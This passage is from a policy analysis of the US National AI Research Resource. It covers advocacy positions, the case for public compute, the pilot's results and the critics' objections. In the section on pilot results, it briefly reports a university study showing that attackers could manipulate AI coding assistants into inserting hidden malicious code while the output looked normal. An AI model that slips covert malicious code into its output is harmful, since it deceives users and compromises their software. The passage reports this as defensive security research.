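In June 2025, FAS also published a policy memo on AI research, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025). Jam Kraprayoon, an outside author, argued that government and business would adopt advanced AI more readily if researchers could show that it was reliable and secure. FAS describes him as an analyst at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and published the memo with the work of other fellows in an FAS programme.

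Kraprayoon made three main recommendations. The first was that the White House science office and NSF set priorities for research on AI assurance and security, and write them into the AI Action Plan and the government's AI research strategy. The second was that agencies form a research consortium and use faster ways of awarding money. IAPS's summary of the memo describes the consortium as a partnership of government, AI companies and others. The third was a new AI Frontier Science Fellowship to bring technical experts into the field. None of the three was to establish or fund the NAIRR.

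Such a consortium could let researchers study the inner workings of a company's most advanced model, which requires access from the company no matter how many chips they have. The NAIRR would help more with independent work on open models, and would serve many fields besides AI security. The two proposals complement each other but could compete for the same NSF funds, and publishing the memo does not show which one FAS would put first.

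The lists of supporters for the current bills also leave FAS's position unclear. The House committee lists IEEE-USA, the non-profit SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council. Young's office lists SeedAI and the Council, along with Indiana University, the AI Policy Network, Cognizant, the Business Software Alliance and TechNet. FAS is not on either list or on the one from Heinrich's office.

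These lists are incomplete. Heinrich's office leaves out TechNet, whose president praises the bill in Young's release. MacKenzie writes in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* that ARI endorsed the bill when it was introduced in this Congress, but the House committee does not name ARI. FAS was also missing from the lists in 2023, the year it signed its first letter for the earlier House bill, so its absence now is weak evidence that it has changed its position. But its earlier letters do not commit it to supporting the new texts, especially S. 4441, which drops the 2023 bill's priority for public-interest research.

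## The arguments for public compute and the evidence from the pilot

FAS's clearest statements on the NAIRR are the short coalition letters it signed in 2023 and 2024. Other supporters have made the case in more detail. They argue that unequal access to compute limits who can do AI research, that universities need computers to train people and check companies' claims, and that companies spend too little on research that mainly benefits the public. FAS endorsed the first argument and part of the second. It has published versions of the third, but in memos that don't mention the NAIRR.

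### Who gets to do AI research

The argument about access starts from the premise that many AI experiments need more compute than a typical university can afford. A researcher's access to compute then depends heavily on the institution's wealth and industry contacts. Researchers with little compute choose smaller questions or leave the field, so some good ideas go untested. If a public pool gave these researchers enough computing time, they would test some of those ideas.

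The 2023 letter made the core of this argument, that the cost of computing holds back smaller public universities and community colleges. FAS's September 2024 endorsements reflect a similar concern, though the bills it endorsed dealt with faculty, training and guidance. The NAIRR Task Force went further and linked unequal access to a narrower range of ideas in AI and to biases in AI systems.

There is good evidence that academic AI researchers are short of computing power. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Wealthy universities are constrained too. In *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*, McKenzie (2024) reports testimony from Georgia Tech, which spends around $200 million a year on AI-related research. One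 researcher there used up an institute's monthly ChatGPT budget of $1,000 in a day by switching to a more advanced model.

The shortage also affects what academics study. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes academics who have resigned themselves to projects that their own machines can handle. Existing national supercomputers often don't suit their needs. Applicants must describe their work in advance, which is hard in exploratory research, and a shared queue can delay an experiment just before a conference deadline. Many groups run their own clusters instead, and graduate students lose research time maintaining them. More public computing time will therefore help only if researchers can get it quickly and use it easily.

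It is harder to show that the shortage deprives the field of good ideas. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers with more compute tended to receive more citations. But strong research groups may attract both compute and citations, so the correlation doesn't show that extra chips would improve a weaker group's work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading conferences on language processing, is more sceptical, as its title indicates. Studies of published papers also miss the projects that matter most to this argument, those that researchers never started because they lacked compute.

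### Training people and checking companies' claims

Students learn AI partly by building and running models, so universities need compute to teach it. Experts quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said their students wanted to do interesting projects but had no access to GPUs. Even where a university has a supercomputing centre, researchers use most of the capacity. The experts also wanted technical staff to help lecturers use the machines, but companies often hire such staff away.

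The Federation of American Scientists made the training argument in its own name in the 2023 letter and again when it endorsed the three AI bills in 2024.

The argument that public compute would help check companies' claims comes mainly from other supporters. Companies produce much of the evidence about how capable and safe their models are, and they have a commercial interest in the results. To test those claims, outsiders need skills, compute and access to the models. Universities have many of the skills, and public compute would supply one of the things they lack. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who had used the pilot, argued in Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* that public resources should support outside testing of closed models and a better public understanding of how the leading systems work.

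Having compute does not guarantee access to closed models, however. GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* recommended letting researchers spend their NAIRR budgets on using models through an API, which sends their questions to a model on someone else's computers. This would help them test how a closed model behaves, but they still couldn't examine its internal workings, a limit of API-based research that Gil and Jha identify. An independent laboratory can study an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, far more thoroughly.

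### Research that companies underfund

The third argument is that some research on AI safety and security benefits everyone, including a company's competitors, so no company has enough reason to pay for it. Academics have more reason to do this work but often lack the compute. If the government pays for the compute, more of the research will happen.

FAS has published two memos by fellows in its AI safety policy programme that support the premise about companies. Kraprayoon expected companies to fix faults that lose them customers, such as bad customer service from a chatbot, but to neglect costly basic research with little immediate commercial return. Kraprayoon's proposed fellowship would give doctoral students and postdocs computing resources as well as money, and the whole programme would cost about $40 million a year. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*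 proposes federal funding for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, including grants, prizes and tax credits.

Unlike these memos, the Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) links research on explainable AI to the NAIRR. The advocacy group argued that companies have the resources to make AI systems explainable but prioritize products, while universities have the right incentives but lack advanced chips. It therefore wanted the NAIRR to be permanent and fully funded. David Bau, who directs a national interpretability research facility at Northeastern University, and several co-authors asked NSF and other agencies for computers dedicated to the field.

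Companies pay for some of this work, and the FAS interpretability memo credits the leading developers with several recent advances. Supporters therefore have to show that companies do less than the public needs, which is plausible but hard to measure. Even if they are right, computing time may not be the best thing to fund, because a safety researcher may have more need of a salary or a company's permission to study its model. A general pool will support safety research only to the extent that NSF gives such projects time, and the current Senate bill would not require NSF to favour them.

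### What the pilot has achieved

The pilot had made more than 150 awards by October 2024, according to Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. After two years it had reached over 600 teams of researchers and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, with users in every state as well as the capital and Puerto Rico. In September 2026, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. Bruch's figure of about 900 includes educators as well as research teams.

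This is rapid growth for a programme that relies on existing budgets and gifts. The geographical spread is less informative than it sounds, because a state counts even if its only project is at its richest university. The pilot has reached some places with little compute, such as Southern Oregon University, which used it to teach undergraduates the basics of machine learning. Other awards went to people who could probably have found computing time elsewhere, such as David Baker of the University of Washington, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, who received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer.

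Some projects have produced clear results. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot's computers to study AI coding assistants and found that an attacker could manipulate an assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. This project fits all three arguments because a less wealthy university found a security weakness in a type of product that companies sell widely. A team at Cornell built KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI models try to tie and untie knots. The models managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

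At Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, Feng Liu's group develops AI models to help doctors locate the part of the brain that causes a patient's seizures. In Government Technology's article *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*, Liu said the pilot cut training time from a few weeks to a few days and helped the group finish a paper. The group already had a few GPUs, so it might have finished the paper later without the pilot.

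Nobody knows how many of the pilot's projects would have happened without it. NSF says only that the work "may have been difficult or impossible" otherwise. When a House member asked in 2024 how Congress should judge the pilot, an NSF official named two indicators: the number of underserved researchers it reached and the variety of their projects. Both measure the pilot's activity rather than its effect. NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposed to examine either the pilot's lessons or its early outcomes, in a single topic area, with methods such as interviews and document review, but doesn't mention a comparison group. NSF could learn more by tracking applicants who were narrowly rejected and checking how many did the research anyway.

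The evidence on demand is also mixed. Government Technology reports that a shortage of GPUs limits both experienced users and newcomers, but also that many researchers don't know what the pilot offers or which resource would suit them. One partner, Vocareum, offered online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students, more than three times as many as NSF had counted in the whole pilot after two years.

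The National Research Platform, a shared academic network with more than 1,400 GPUs, shows that GPUs can be scarce even while some sit idle. Researchers may queue for the newest chips and leave older ones unused. According to *The National Research Platform* (2025), average use of the network's GPUs rose from about 21 to 31 percent after it introduced a reservation system for one popular model. Better scheduling and user support can therefore add useful capacity without new hardware. This is a good argument for the operations center, whose lead institution also runs the network.

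### What a million GPU hours can buy

NSF confirms that the cloud company Voltage Park pledged one million hours on NVIDIA's H100, a powerful AI chip. This is one of the pilot's largest gifts of computing time. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its top speed for this kind of work, the total is:

1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

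Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The Voltage Park gift is about a seventieth of that threshold. Since the threshold is an upper limit, the gift could be a larger share of the compute some of these models needed.

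A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the whole gift would be enough to train it four or five times. It could instead train about seventeen models with 7 billion parameters on two trillion tokens each. A team could use such models for controlled experiments, changing one thing about the training each time and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Adapting or examining an existing open-weight model usually takes much less compute.

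The gift would not let academics repeat the training of a leading model, let alone train several versions to find out why it behaves as it does. They also couldn't use small models to study behaviour that appears only in much larger ones. Large training runs need many connected chips at once, so a million hours split into many small allocations would not support one big experiment. If 600 projects shared the gift equally, each would get about 1,700 hours, or 17 days on four chips.

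Critics can reasonably say that such sums are too small to matter at the frontier. Lambert found the pilot's credits useful but "nowhere near a major amount of compute". As a partial solution, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested at the 2024 House hearing that the NAIRR reserve some of its compute for a few large projects each year and let a consortium choose them. Lambert also wanted to concentrate resources, prioritizing language model research over applications in fields such as weather forecasting.

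Concentrating compute in a few large awards would make the NAIRR more useful for safety research and for checking companies' claims, but it would leave less for other researchers. Judging the programme by how many underserved researchers it reaches gives NSF a reason to make many small awards instead. The Task Force's $2.6 billion plan was large enough for both approaches, but the pilot is so small that NSF has to choose between them.

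### Dependence on large companies

In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study AI's effects on society, advised the Task Force to recommend against a shared resource altogether. Their *Democratize AI?* (2021) argued that the NAIRR would have to license its infrastructure from the same large technology companies whose power it was supposed to offset, so public money would strengthen those companies and make them harder to regulate. The two organisations preferred to fund scholarships for underrepresented students and research on AI's social effects, including work in law, anthropology and history that needs little compute. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still sceptical after the pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

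The NAIRR has depended less on companies than these critics predicted. McKenzie reports that the first six computing systems in the pilot were all at national laboratories or university centres. NSF is also paying for Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas. It expects Horizon to have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, NSF's largest system in 2024.

The objection is stronger against the donated part, much of which is time on the donors' own clouds. A group that builds its software around one company's tools may have to become a paying customer when the credits run out. Researchers who rely on a company's credits to test its models are in a more awkward position, because the company could influence them without interfering with their findings, by declining to renew the credits. Public machines avoid most of these problems, though many of them still use NVIDIA's chips. They also need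 appropriations, so a CREATE AI Act without funding would do little to reduce dependence on companies.

### Cheaper models and the move to industry

Another objection is that the need for public compute is shrinking. AI models of a given quality keep getting cheaper, and researchers can download powerful open-weight models instead of training their own. This weakens the case for spending public money on training general-purpose models from scratch. But a downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and the largest models need several at once. Better open models also give academics more to do with a modest allocation, such as testing for security flaws or studying how a model reaches its answers.

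Chips may also be hard to get. *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), from CASC, a coalition of academic computing centres, describes a "supply crisis" for GPUs and memory as generative AI has spread. CASC's members would benefit from more public spending on computing, but such a shortage would harm universities particularly badly because they cannot outbid technology companies.

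A more basic objection is that AI research has already moved to industry and public compute won't bring it back. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the research group Epoch AI identified no notable models from universities in 2024. The NAIRR could not reverse this shift at anything like its planned size, because compute is only one of the companies' advantages. But universities can be useful without building the leading models. They still train many of the people companies hire, and they can publish findings a company would rather keep private.

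Stanford HAI, whose co-directors were among the first to call for a NAIRR, points out that academics have often done important work that industry would not have pursued alone, such as early research on internet protocols. This is a good reason to fund academic research, but it doesn't show how much of the money should go to compute. In late 2024, Lambert warned that academic laboratories were already losing relevance and that a NAIRR built five years later might come too late to help.
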